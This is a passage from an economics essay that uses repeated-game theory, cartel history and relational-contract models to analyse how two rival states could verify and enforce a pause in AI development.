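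A cartel of this kind may also do better by asking for slightly less than full restraint. In an MIT lecture, Ellison (2022) explains that a small cut from the price that maximises joint profit barely lowers that profit but noticeably reduces each firm's temptation to cheat. The running example cannot show this effect because it has only two actions. In a real agreement, permitting some work that matters little to the balance between the rivals could reduce the temptation to cheat by more than it reduces the value of the pause.

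### The railway cartel

Green and Porter thought American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their conditions well. The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel, legal at the time, of the railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. Its organiser, Albert Fink, set and published an official rate. According to Ellison, Fink could measure the volume on each line precisely by paying people to count the loaded cars as they left Chicago. He could not see whether a railroad was secretly charging some customers less than the official rate.

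Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly records from 1880 to 1886 to test whether railroad prices had switched between collusion and competition. He had to separate such switches from ordinary changes in demand and cost. Ice closed the Great Lakes for several months each year and removed the cheaper water route, which shifted demand for rail without changing how the railroads set prices. A price war changed how they set prices without changing demand at any given price. Porter used these two sources of variation to estimate both demand and supply, and he rejected the hypothesis that no switch had taken place.

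Ellison gives the average rate as about 28 cents per hundred pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars, which took up about 28 per cent of the period. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, show how much the dating of the wars depends on the method. Of the 328 weeks, 125 fall outside the stable periods according to reports from the time, but only 82 do according to Porter's statistical estimate. Both methods count all of 1880 as stable.

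Green and Porter give a worked example with roughly the values Porter estimated. In each cooperative week, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling low enough to start a price war, and each war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. The pause game follows a similar pattern, with an average of twenty rounds of restraint before each eight-round race.

Two price levels do not prove that the wars deterred cheating, however. Wars deter cheating only if they are more likely after something that looks like cheating. Ellison (1994) reworked the data to look for such triggers and reported "some support" for Green and Porter's theory. The wars did come in unbroken stretches. By the estimates he gives in the lecture, a cooperative week had a 97 per cent chance of being followed by another, and a week of price war only a 7 per cent chance of being followed by cooperation. Wars also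 seemed more likely to start after one railroad had taken an unusually large share of the traffic, but this effect was only marginally significant and much too weak to deter cheating. A railroad that cheated could gain a tenth of the market while raising the chance of a war by only a few percentage points, which means that q in the pause game was barely above f.

Ellison considers two explanations. The first is that Fink may have been too slow to start price wars, which would have given the railroads good reason to cheat. Ellison finds suggestive evidence that they did cheat. In some periods demand at the official rate was suspiciously high, as it would be if customers were really paying less. The second is that Fink may have relied on a stronger signal that is missing from the surviving data. With only eight to eleven price wars to study, it is hard to choose between them.

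Mariuzzo and Walsh add grain prices in Chicago and New York. They find that unexpected movements in New York prices set off the unstable periods and that unusual market shares did not. They take this as support for Green and Porter, in whose model an outside shock starts every war. The finding fits the part of the theory about false alarms, but it is weaker evidence of deterrence, because a railroad that secretly cut its rates did not thereby move the price of grain in New York. If Fink had responded only to such shocks, a war would have been equally likely whether or not anyone had cheated, so q would have equalled f and the wars would have deterred nobody.

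Evidence from other cartels suggests that information does matter. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein examines the documents of the bromine cartel from 1885 to 1914 and finds that its success depended partly on what its members could observe and how well they could design rewards and punishments. But cartels have one advantage over an AI pause. A railroad could put its rate back up after a price war, and the next period of cooperation was much like the last, whereas AI rivals who race for eight rounds keep whatever they have learned.

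### Judging a long record

The waste comes from acting on single alarms, when a record of many rounds separates accidents from deliberate cheating far better. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed by Accident*, considers a tax office that finds unreported income and cannot tell whether the taxpayer lied or made an honest mistake. The office would like to be lenient about mistakes, but leniency encourages deliberate evasion. This problem has no good solution in a single encounter, but if the office deals with the same taxpayer repeatedly, it can tolerate offences up to the rate that accidents would explain, plus a margin that shrinks as the record grows, and punish only taxpayers who exceed that limit.

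Wolitzky describes a similar device, the review strategy, which Roy Radner used in 1985. The players collect signals for a fixed number of rounds and only then decide whether to reward or punish. Suppose the two rivals review the closed rival's record every 40 rounds and punish it for six or more alarms. A rival that always complies sets off two alarms on average, and one that always advances sets off twelve. If the alarms are independent, the binomial distribution implies that about 1.4 per cent of compliers are punished and 0.9 per cent of constant violators escape punishment. Under the single-alarm rule, a complying rival would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over the same 40 rounds.

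The review is much less effective against a rival that cheats in moderation. One that advances in every fourth round sets off four or five alarms on average and escapes punishment about 72 per cent of the time. A single advance raises the chance of punishment by less than one percentage point. If the alarms are public as they occur, the closed rival can also adjust its conduct to its record. With no alarms after 35 rounds, it can advance in the last five without any risk of reaching the six that trigger punishment. Once it has six, further advances before the review ends cannot add to its punishment.

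The punishment must also come soon enough to deter cheating. Wolitzky puts the longest useful review at about 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or ten when δ is 0.9. At that discount factor, a payoff 40 rounds away is worth about 1.5 per cent of its face value. A closed rival that advanced throughout a 40-round review would gain almost 20 in present terms and lose only about 0.3 from the permanent race that followed. A 40-round review with a permanent race as the penalty can deter even constant cheating only if δ is at least 0.983.

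Greater certainty therefore requires building up a record for 40 rounds, during which the closed rival advances without a response. In each of those rounds, the closed rival collects 5 and the open rival, which keeps pausing, gets 0. If rounds are months, this lasts more than three years. An error rate below 1 per cent is of little use if the open rival can no longer catch up by then.

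## What the folk theorem promises under noise, and where it stops

The eight-round race after an alarm punishes both rivals, although the alarm concerns only one of them. Punishing only the closed rival would waste less, but this is possible only when the signals show which side may have cheated.

### A failure that either partner could have caused

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, show the loss that results when nobody can tell who is to blame for a failure. Two partners run a project that succeeds or fails in each period. Each chooses an effort level and cannot see the other's choice. The chance of success is the sum of the two efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Each partner gains 1 from success and nothing from failure. An effort of a reduces the payoff of the partner who makes it by ka², where k measures how burdensome the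 work is.

Each partner bears the whole cost of extra effort but gets only half the benefit, so in a single round both work too little. If k is 2.8, the possibilities are as follows.

| | Effort by each partner | Chance of success | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round equilibrium | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Best equilibrium of the repeated game | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Efficient outcome | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

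The payoff cannot exceed 0.30 at any discount factor below 1, so repetition brings even very patient partners little more than a third of the possible gain.

This happens for the same reason that the discount factor dropped out of the formula for shared penalties. To deter shirking, both partners must expect lower future payoffs after a failure than after a success, since either may have caused the failure. Every failure therefore destroys value. Greater patience allows a smaller drop in the average payoff, but the present value of the drop must still match the gain from shirking.

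The partners can avoid this loss only if their project never fails when both are honest. In the best equilibrium, each makes an effort of 0.5, which guarantees success but is more than the project justifies. A failure then proves that somebody shirked, and both revert to the one-round equilibrium forever. With k at 2.8, the partners also need a discount factor of at least about 0.98.

Partners who did not discount the future at all could reach the efficient payoff, so even slight impatience makes a large difference. Fudenberg and Maskin contrast this with two-player games under perfect observation, where slight impatience makes no such difference.

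Wolitzky explains why replacing a joint loss with a payment from one partner to the other fails here. If the first partner pays the second after every failure, the first has more reason to work, but the second now profits from failure and so has less reason to work.

The pause would have the same problem if both rivals were hidden and the only evidence was something like an unexplained surge in world demand for advanced chips. A surge might occur in 5 per cent of rounds when both pause and in 30 per cent when either one advances. If one rival had to pay the other after each surge, a payment just large enough to cancel the payer's gain of 2 from advancing would add 2 to the recipient's gain from advancing.

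### What the signals must distinguish

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff can arise in equilibrium, despite noisy public signals, if the players discount the future little enough. The central condition, which concerns attribution, is that there are patterns of play from which no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of public signals as a deviation by another.

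To put this in symbols, let p(s | x, y) be the probability of signal s when the open rival does x and the closed rival does y, with P for pause and A for advance. Three lists of probabilities matter when both rivals are supposed to be pausing:

p(· | P, P), p(· | A, P) and p(· | P, A).

Attribution is possible if these lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Each rival's advance then changes the signals, and neither rival can imitate the other's advance by advancing some of the time.

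A single alarm that covers both rivals always fails this test. Each list has only two entries, the chance of an alarm and the chance of silence, and three lists of two numbers are never linearly independent. This is true even if the alarm is more sensitive to one rival. Suppose it sounds in 5 per cent of rounds under a joint pause, in 30 per cent if the closed rival advances and in 40 per cent if the open rival does. If the open rival advanced in five rounds out of seven, the alarm would sound in 30 per cent of rounds, the same rate as if the closed rival always advanced.

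When only one rival is closed, the public record contains both the open rival's action and the alarm, so there are four possible signals. Their probabilities with the running example's alarm are as follows.

| Actions | Open rival seen pausing, silence | Open rival seen pausing, alarm | Open rival seen advancing, silence | Open rival seen advancing, alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
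| Only the closed rival advances | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the open rival advances | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

No row is a weighted sum of the others, so the record passes. If q equalled f, the first two rows would be identical and the record would fail. Monitoring has a product structure when the public signal has a separate part for each player, and each part depends only on that player's action. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) calls this structure very special but notes that it covers games with one-sided imperfect monitoring, such as those between an employer and a worker.

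Radner and colleagues explain informally why it helps if only one player's actions are hidden. A player whose actions are hidden needs a reward after good signals and a penalty after bad ones, and the two must average out to its agreed payoff. If both players' actions are hidden, a good result may call for rewarding both at once, which is possible only if the agreed payoffs fall short of the best available. If only one player's actions are hidden, the other can provide the reward out of its own payoff and collect the penalty after a bad signal.

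The proof of the 1994 theorem makes this exchange precise. When the signals distinguish one player's deviations from the other's, the players can provide incentives by transferring future payoffs between them at a fixed rate, without lowering the weighted total. Songzi Du later found a mistake in the proof of the lemma behind this step. An *Erratum* gives a correct proof of the lemma as originally stated.

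### Making the closed rival pay

In the pause game, the transfer could be a visible payment from the closed rival to the open one in the round after each alarm, while both continue to pause. A secret advance gains the closed rival 2 and raises the chance of an alarm by 25 percentage points. Because the payment falls due one round later, the sum that cancels the gain is

2/(0.9 × 0.25) ≈ 8.9.

A closed rival that always complies is still penalized after one round in twenty. This lowers its average payoff from 3 to 2.6 and raises the open rival's to 3.4. The total is 6, the same as under perfect observation, compared with 5.2 under the best shared penalty.

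The closed rival must also prefer paying to refusing. If it pays, it loses 8.9 at once and keeps a pause worth 2.6 per round, or 26 in present value, which leaves about 17.1. If it refuses, the pause ends and the race that follows is worth 10, so it pays. Wolitzky uses the same scheme for a partnership in which each partner has a separate signal and refusal ends cooperation for good.

The sum is more than four times what each side gains per round from a joint pause rather than a race. In equilibrium, the rival that pays it has done nothing wrong, so the payment is more like an insurance premium for being hard to observe than a fine. A government might struggle to explain it at home, particularly if the public took it as an admission of guilt.

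The open rival could return the expected cost as a flat payment of 0.4 in every round, whether or not an alarm had sounded. Both would then average 3. The closed rival's incentive to comply in any round would not change, because the refund does not depend on the alarm. It would, however, have more to lose from refusing to pay. Without the refund, the alarm must meet the same condition as under a permanent race, q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2f. With a refund that equalises the two averages, the condition becomes

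q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + f.

False alarms now raise the required detection rate in one way instead of two, because they no longer reduce the value of the pause to the closed rival. In the running example, the required rate falls from 21 to 16 per cent.

Rivals that cannot exchange money can transfer value through their later actions. After an alarm, the open rival could advance in plain view for a few rounds while the closed rival kept pausing. In each of these rounds, the closed rival would get 0 and the open rival 5, instead of 3 each, so their combined payoff would fall by 1. Between three and four rounds would be enough to deter cheating. The averages compared below exclude rare runs of repeated alarms.

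| Response to an alarm | Closed rival | Open rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent race | 2.38 | 2.38 | 4.76 |
| Best shared penalty | 2.60 | 2.60 | 5.20 |
| Open rival advances alone for three or four rounds | 2.60 | 3.27 | 5.87 |
| Payment by the closed rival | 2.60 | 3.40 | 6.00 |
| Payment with a flat refund | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

The payoffs leave out a drawback of an open advance of this kind. If the pause is meant to keep anyone from building a dangerous system, a penalty that allows one side to build it defeats that purpose.

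Whatever form the penalty takes, the open rival must be able to see that the closed rival has carried it out. Money paid into an account meets this requirement, as do chips handed over to a third country. The open rival could not verify that the closed rival had deleted a trained model or shut down a hidden site, so the closed rival would have no more reason to carry out those penalties than it has to pause when nobody is watching. The open rival's licensed advance has the same weakness, because the closed rival must keep pausing during it and only the alarm can show whether it does. The closed rival's temptation is smaller in those rounds, however, since advancing against an advancing opponent gains it 1 rather than 2.

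Without a refund, the payments also let the open rival gain 8.9 from each false alarm, so the scheme depends on that rival being unable to set off or invent an alarm.

### Patience measured against information

The 1994 theorem holds the signal fixed and lets the players become more patient. For any alarm that meets its conditions, some discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation, but it might be 0.9 or 0.9999. Assessing a pause that may lapse at the next change of government requires a more definite answer.

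Sugaya and Wolitzky, whose limit on the gain from undetected cheating applied to nearly invisible rivals, let the discount factor and the signal vary together. For an alarm that either sounds or stays silent, their measure of detectability is

(q − f)²/[f(1 − f)].

Detectability compares the change that cheating makes to the signal with the signal's ordinary variation under compliance. It is about 1.3 in the running example. The outcome depends on the ratio of the discount rate, 1 − δ, to detectability. When the ratio is large, as it is for a rival whose cheating is almost undetectable, the two sides race almost all the time. When the ratio is small and the public signal has a separate part for each player, patient players can again sustain almost any outcome that is better for both than the one-round equilibrium.

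The ratio in the running example is about 0.08, but the theorems leave a wide gap between "large" and "small". Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate bounds for a prisoner's dilemma with very short rounds and noise about both players. The players can get 90 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation only if the ratio is 0.5 or lower, and the method guarantees that result only if the ratio is about 0.003 or lower. The theorems show whether a change in monitoring or patience makes a pause easier or harder to sustain, but a negotiator still has to calculate whether a particular alarm is good enough.

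Wolitzky attributes the limit to chance variation in long reviews. At a discount factor of 0.99, the longest useful review lasts about 100 rounds. Over that many rounds, the number of alarms varies by roughly 10 through chance alone, so one extra advance changes the verdict at most about one time in ten.

The positive theorem also requires that no signal be too rare relative to the discount rate. The strictest alarm setting in the previous section has a detectability of about 1, not far below that of the standard alarm, but it sounded too rarely to support a pause.

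A higher discount factor δ can reflect shorter rounds rather than more patience. Rivals that respond every week have a higher δ than equally patient rivals that respond every month, but they also learn less between moves. If a meter reading averages 1.12 standard deviations higher over a round when the closed rival advances, the full reading, with no alarm cut-off, has a detectability of 2.5. Dividing each round into ten lowers the discount rate from 0.1 to about 0.01, but it also lowers detectability to 0.13, because each reading contains only a tenth of the evidence. The ratio of the discount rate to detectability doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, and dividing the rounds further barely changes it.

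### Faster moves and later reports

Under perfect monitoring, a lower interest rate, shorter periods between moves, and a shorter wait before accumulated information is released all make cooperation easier. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) shows that under noisy monitoring a lower interest rate still helps, but the other two changes make cooperation harder when the interest rate is already low.

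Evidence can take the form of an all-clear, perhaps from an inspector who occasionally manages to confirm that a site is idle. In this example, an all-clear arrives at least once in 90 per cent of months if the closed rival is pausing and in 30 per cent if it is advancing. If rounds last a month and the two sides race for a time after any month without an all-clear, the false-alarm rate is 0.10 and the detection rate is 0.70. By the formula for shared penalties, the pause is then worth 3 − 2/(7 − 1), or about 2.67.

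If both sides now move every week and respond to every week without an all-clear, false alarms become common. A compliant rival gets no all-clear in 56 per cent of weeks, compared with 91 per cent for a rival that advances, so the detection rate is now only 1.6 times the false-alarm rate. A shared penalty can sustain the pause only if that ratio is at least two, however patient the two sides are. The pause therefore cannot last, even though the inspector is working exactly as before.

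Delaying the inspector's reports can make the pause sustainable again. Both sides still move weekly, but the inspector withholds the weekly results until the end of the month, and the two sides race only if all four are blank. This happens in 10 per cent of months under compliance, and an advance in any one week raises the chance to about 16 per cent. With a penalty just large enough to deter that advance, the pause is worth about 2.2. This works because one possible penalty at the end of the month deters cheating in all four weeks, so the sides need to carry out penalties much less often.

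The delay works only if the closed rival also has to wait for the findings. If it learned of an all-clear in the first week, it would know that no penalty could follow that month and could advance safely for the remaining three weeks. An inspectorate that shared its findings with the inspected side during the month, as a natural courtesy, would undo the benefit.

Alarms that are rare events stay informative when rounds get shorter, because the false-alarm and detection rates fall almost in proportion. An alarm that is six times as likely under an advance remains at least six times as likely. Shorter rounds therefore do the most harm when the evidence is reassurance that usually arrives but takes time.

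The collapse also depends on punishing both sides equally. In *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) find a bound on cooperation that does not change with how often the players move when each player has a separate signal of this kind. The earlier result differs, they explain, because Pearce and colleagues consider a single shared signal and, more importantly, equilibria in which both players always act alike. In the weekly example, payments with a flat refund would keep the pause going, because a missing all-clear would then transfer value from one rival to the other without destroying any.

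### Choosing an equilibrium and keeping to it

If patient rivals can pay each other, they could sustain more outcomes, because they can divide the total of 6 in many ways. Some divisions leave the closed rival little better off than it would be in a race, and others do the same to the open rival. Only the closed rival will want the refund. The theorem gives no reason to expect one division over another, and permanent racing also remains possible.

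Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, prove an "unrefinable" folk theorem. For any feasible payoffs at or above the players' minimax levels, some slight change in the players' beliefs makes those payoffs the only ones consistent with rational play. An analyst who does not know the rivals' beliefs exactly therefore cannot use rationality alone to rule out any of these outcomes, including the bad equilibria. Which outcome occurs depends on matters outside the model, such as what the two sides said to each other when they signed.

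Renegotiation threatens payments less than it threatens a shared race, because both sides would gain by calling off the race. Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007), in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, point out that if play always stays on the Pareto frontier, where no player can gain unless another loses, the players can never unanimously prefer a different equilibrium. After an alarm in the payment scheme, the two sides still share a total of 6 per round, and the open rival has no reason to forgive the 8.9 it is owed.

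The threat that enforces the payment is more vulnerable, because a race after a refusal hurts both sides. But the race need not be permanent, since the open rival could suspend the pause only until the closed rival pays. The closed rival would get about 16.4 (1 + 0.9 × 17.1) by refusing for one round and then paying, less than the 17.1 from paying at once. The open rival would also do better by holding out for a round and collecting (39.6) than by forgiving the debt and resuming the pause (34).

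But the two could do better still by settling. If the closed rival offered 6 immediately, it would keep 20 and the open rival would have 40. Both would have more than after a round of racing followed by full payment. But if the closed rival expected to settle for 6 after every alarm, advancing secretly would gain it 2 and add only 1.35 to its expected payments, so it would come out ahead.

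## Evidence that only the watching side sees

In the schemes described so far, both rivals know when an alarm has sounded, but with secret intelligence only the open rival knows. Suppose an engineer in the closed rival's largest laboratory reports to the open rival's intelligence service. The closed rival never learns what the engineer reported, or even whether there was a report. This makes the alarm much harder to use, although it is as accurate as before.

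### Why a private alarm goes unanswered

Suppose the closed rival is certain to pause as long as the open rival does, and the open rival plans to advance after any alarm. When an alarm arrives, the open rival knows it is false. It also knew this when alarms were public, but it raced because the closed rival had seen the same alarm and was about to race. This time the closed rival has seen nothing and is about to pause. Advancing would give the open rival 5 once and then a race, an average of 1.4, whereas ignoring the alarm lets it keep getting 3. It therefore ignores every alarm, and the closed rival can predict this, so it advances.

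A different punishment would not help. The closed rival's future behaviour depends on its own past actions and on what it has seen the open rival do. If the closed rival is certain to have paused, the open rival learns nothing about those actions or observations from an alarm. It should therefore expect the same behaviour after an alarm as after silence, and the same choice is best in both cases. It could respond differently to an alarm only if it were exactly indifferent between pausing and advancing. Much of the theory of private monitoring is about how to create this indifference.

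### Doubt that has to be renewed

An alarm matters only if the open rival already has some doubt about the closed rival. Suppose again that the closed rival may be untrustworthy, in which case it always advances. Without evidence, the open rival would pause if it saw at least a 38.5 per cent chance that the closed rival was trustworthy. Pausing is less risky if the open rival can wait for further alarms, and with the running example's alarm it does best to keep pausing until its trust has fallen to about 20 per cent. A single alarm lowers trust that far only if trust was below about 60 per cent beforehand.

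An alarm has even less effect after a good record. If an open rival starts with 50 per cent trust in a closed one, an alarm in the first round would cut that trust to 14 per cent, and the open rival would act. Five rounds without an alarm would raise its trust to 82 per cent, and an alarm would then lower it only to 43 per cent. A closed rival with a clean record could therefore risk an advance, knowing that the open rival would not act on the first alarm.

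In Bhaskar and van Damme's model, a seller's fruit sometimes spoils on its way to the customer. The seller also occasionally sends bad fruit on purpose, which keeps the customer unsure whether a bad delivery was an accident. Suppose good fruit is worth 10 to the customer and bad fruit is worth nothing. The price is 6, and the seller earns 3 by sending good fruit and 5 by sending bad fruit. One good shipment in twenty spoils. If the customer stops buying forever after a bad delivery, a seller with a δ of 0.9 strictly prefers to be honest. But then the customer knows that every bad delivery is an accident and keeps buying, so the threat to stop is not credible.

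The seller will randomise only if honesty and cheating are equally profitable, but at a δ of 0.9 cheating would lose it too much future business. Bhaskar and van Damme solve this with a random event that both sides see and that is unrelated to the fruit, such as a change in the weather. When it happens, both sides ignore the past and start again. With these figures, it has to happen in 53 per cent of periods. A boycott then costs the seller so little that it is willing to cheat. In each period the seller must start cheating with a probability of at least 4 per cent, because if it were more honest, the customer would forgive bad deliveries. If only 1 per cent of shipments spoiled, a probability of about 1 per cent would be enough, and as spoilage disappears the outcome approaches full honesty.

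For a pause, this would mean amnesties at random times, even when the open rival thought it had probably been deceived. A fixed date would not work, since the closed rival could advance freely just before it. Without the random event, Bhaskar and van Damme could not construct an equilibrium with any cooperation in this setting, though they could not rule one out. The customer in their model also has better evidence than the open rival, because a good delivery proves that the seller was honest, while a silent alarm is only weak evidence that the closed rival complied. The arrangement would also be politically difficult, because few governments would sign a treaty that worked only if one party sometimes broke it.

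### Signals that are almost shared

Shared punishments can fail even when both sides almost always see the same signal. Suppose a meter sends each report to both capitals, but the two copies differ one time in a thousand. Mailath and Morris (2002), in *Repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, found that a difference this small often stops the permanent trigger strategy from being an equilibrium.

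Under a permanent trigger, a single alarm decides what a player does for ever, however long ago it came. If only one capital received the alarm, it races while the other pauses. It may later conclude from further signals that this has happened, and then it no longer wants to follow its plan. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, extend the result to a broad class of strategies in which early signals can matter indefinitely, provided that private signals vary enough in what they reveal about the other side. Strategies that depend only on the last few signals remain equilibria, as long as each player strictly prefers to follow them. The two capitals' last ten reports match 99 per cent of the time, whatever happened before.

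A short memory can still cause large losses. Suppose the rivals race whenever an alarm has sounded in the last eight rounds. During the race the closed rival is advancing, so the alarm sounds in 30 per cent of rounds, and it takes about 55 rounds to get eight silent ones in a row. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, show that very patient players can avoid such losses if they share a random signal and the public record distinguishes every combination of actions. Their players alternate long stretches of ordinary play with short ones in which their actions signal what should come next. The memory this requires grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

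Having one open rival helps sustain the pause, because both sides always agree on whether that rival has ever advanced. They can therefore base the permanent race on that fact instead of on old alarms. Both advance after an alarm in the latest round, and once the open rival has visibly advanced, they race for ever. If their copies of the latest alarm differ, the confusion lasts one round. Since both strictly prefer to follow this plan when the copies always match, they should also follow it when the copies almost always match. This argument does not apply to a wholly secret alarm, because the closed rival has no copy of it.

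### An alarm worth inventing

Even if the open rival would act on an alarm, it may have a reason to lie about whether one occurred. The payment scheme entitles it to 8.9 for each alarm, so if nobody else can hear the alarm, it will report one in every round.

To keep the open rival honest, the agreement must give it the same payoff whether it reports an alarm or silence. The closed rival must still lose 8.9 after an alarm, or it would cheat. The open rival can't receive that money, so the rivals have to destroy it or give it to someone else. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs 2005) mentions baseball teams that fine their players and give the proceeds to charity.

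A closed rival that complies still loses an average of 0.4 per round to false alarms, which leaves it with 2.6. The open rival gets 3.0, so the total falls from 6 to 5.6. With a flat payment between them, the two could share this loss but not remove it. The open rival would again gain from inventing alarms if the fines went to its allies or to research it would otherwise have funded.

The same problem arises when a worker cannot see the employer's judgement of their work, because the employer can save a bonus by calling good work poor. Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman (2024), in *Robust Relational Contracts with Subjective Performance Evaluation*, describe a solution that they trace to W. Bentley MacLeod and to Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003). When the employer withholds the bonus, the two end their relationship with some probability, set so that the employer's expected loss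 equals the bonus it saves.

In the pause game, the open rival could collect 4.45 from the closed rival after each alarm it reported, while both sides raced for between two and three rounds and lost 4.45 each. The open rival would break even and the closed rival would lose 8.9 in total. This wastes as much as giving the money to charity, but the waste is now AI development that both sides wanted to prevent.

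### Judging less often

Fuchs finds that an employer can reduce the waste by waiting longer between judgements. Let c be the cost of effort, and let p and q′ be the chances of a good result with and without effort. The expected cost of keeping both sides honest is then

c(1 − p)/(p − q′)

for each review, however many rounds the review covers. In the pause game, where a good result is a silent round, this is again 0.4. Rivals that review every round incur this cost every round. With longer reviews they incur it less often, as with the inspector's delayed reports.

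Here too, the closed rival must learn nothing during the review, a condition that secret intelligence meets automatically.

Fuchs's scheme is difficult to use because it requires a large penalty, which falls only if every round of the review went badly. With two-round reviews, a complying closed rival would set off both alarms once in 400 reviews, and the penalty would have to be about 198 to deter an advance in the first round. At a δ of 0.9, the pause is worth at most 20 more to the closed rival than a race, so it would refuse the penalty. Two-round reviews become possible only at a δ of about 0.989. For extremely patient players, the reviews can be very long, and the waste per round almost disappears.

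Bhaskar and colleagues find such contracts unrealistic, since a worker who never makes an effort will probably pass the review. A closed rival that advanced in both rounds would escape the penalty 91 per cent of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues propose reviews with a more ordinary pass mark, which a worker will probably reach only by working consistently.

A more basic objection is that an employer exactly indifferent between two reports has no more reason to tell the truth than to lie. Any small change in its circumstances will then determine its report, regardless of the worker's performance. A government in this position might report an alarm because an election was near or because the two countries had quarrelled over trade, and its reports would then not deter violations. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that, for a large class of equilibria including those in the earlier literature, effort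 cannot be sustained under small private shocks of this kind.

The proposed remedy is for both sides to report at once. The employer says whether the result was good, and the worker says whether he made an effort. If the reports don't match, the worker pays a small fine and the relationship is slightly more likely to end. The worker also has to shirk occasionally, since otherwise the employer could learn nothing from a poor result about what the worker will report. Because the worker sometimes shirks, an employer that sees a poor result thinks he is more likely to admit shirking, and so strictly prefers to report the truth. In a pause, the closed rival would have to advance occasionally and admit it each time.

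### Agreements built on reports

Public reports also let the two sides start and stop a punishment together. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, construct equilibria in which players who see different signals voluntarily disclose them, and use these equilibria to prove folk theorems. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, finds that the need to keep reports honest can cause inefficiency, and that players can reduce it by delaying their reports. Compte also shows that two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

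A third signatory reduces the losses involved in keeping the open rival's reports honest. If the closed rival pays its fines to this third country, the open rival gains nothing by raising a false alarm, and the three countries together lose nothing. The open rival must have no wish to enrich the third country, and the two must be unable to share the fines secretly.

Reports are much less effective when a relationship has a known end. Bhaskar and van Damme consider two traders who exchange fruit a fixed number of times and can complain about what they receive. In the last round, a trader can punish the other only by moving both to a worse arrangement, so a complaint hurts the trader who makes it. Since each expects the other to be honest, neither complains. By backward induction, the threat of complaints fails in every earlier round too.

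### Strategies that need no reports

Another approach is to use a belief-free equilibrium, in which neither player needs to guess what the other has seen because each player's strategy is a best reply whatever information the other has received. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, explains that Ely and Välimäki used such strategies in 2002 to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma, assuming nearly perfect monitoring and sufficiently patient players. Each player randomises so that the other is indifferent between cooperating and cheating.

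In a simple version for the pause game, each rival remembers only the last round. The closed rival keeps pausing while the open rival pauses, and responds to a visible advance by advancing 11 per cent of the time. This response exactly cancels the open rival's gain of 2 from advancing. The open rival is then indifferent between pausing and advancing, so it can respond to an alarm by advancing with a probability that cancels the closed rival's gain from cheating.

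The open rival averages 3 and the closed rival gets 3 − 2f/(q − f), just as when the fines went to charity. But the closed rival must also be willing to pause while the open rival is advancing. Pausing then lowers its payoff by 1 in the current round, so it needs the prospect of a later reward. At a δ of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the alarm must therefore detect at least 47 per cent of advances. The running example's alarm is not good enough. A public alarm needed to detect only 21 per cent for a permanent race to work.

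Heller argues that these equilibria would not last. Since advancing is always among a player's best replies, nothing stops either rival from drifting towards always advancing, and the other's best reply is then to race. He finds that no belief-free equilibrium with any cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma passes even a mild test of stability. Equilibria with public reports are more stable because their players strictly prefer the prescribed actions and are indifferent only about what to report.

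The most general positive result is a folk theorem that Takuo Sugaya published in 2022. It builds on belief-free methods, and Bhaskar and colleagues describe it as a general version of the folk theorem for private monitoring with simultaneous moves. Under the theorem, private signals alone do not rule out cooperation between sufficiently patient players, though players with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 may not be patient enough.

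### Showing the evidence

The open rival could avoid most of these complications by showing its evidence to the closed one. An accusation without evidence might coordinate a race, but the open rival could make it up. A document that the closed rival recognises as genuine rules this out. The payment of 8.9 can then go to the open rival again, and the total returns to 6.

A neutral inspector with its own instruments would have the same effect. Fuchs notes that keeping reports truthful is not a problem when a third party releases the information, as in Pearce and colleagues' work on delayed reports. *Perfect communication equilibria in repeated games with imperfect monitoring* derives a folk theorem for private monitoring in which a mediator handles the players' messages. An inspector that only passed on what the open rival told it would not solve the honesty problem so easily, because the open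 rival could lie to it.

Inspections of AI companies also raise the question of who learns the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers outside evaluators who share their full findings with the developer, and sets out four levels of public disclosure, from no information about the review to a detailed report. An agreement could let the developer block publication of the findings but still require disclosure of the review's purpose and dates. The developer would then know the findings, while a rival would have to guess them. This is the reverse of secret intelligence, where only the watching side knows the result.

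An open rival with genuine proof may still withhold it, because evidence that convinces the closed rival may also expose the engineer who supplied it. Suppose the payment scheme is in force, so that the pause is worth 34 to the open rival from the next round on. Showing the evidence adds 8.9 if the engineer is not discovered. If the engineer is discovered, the open rival can no longer monitor the closed rival, the pause and the payments for it end, and the race that follows is worth 10 to the open rival. The open rival gains by showing its evidence only if the chance of losing the engineer is below about 27 per cent.

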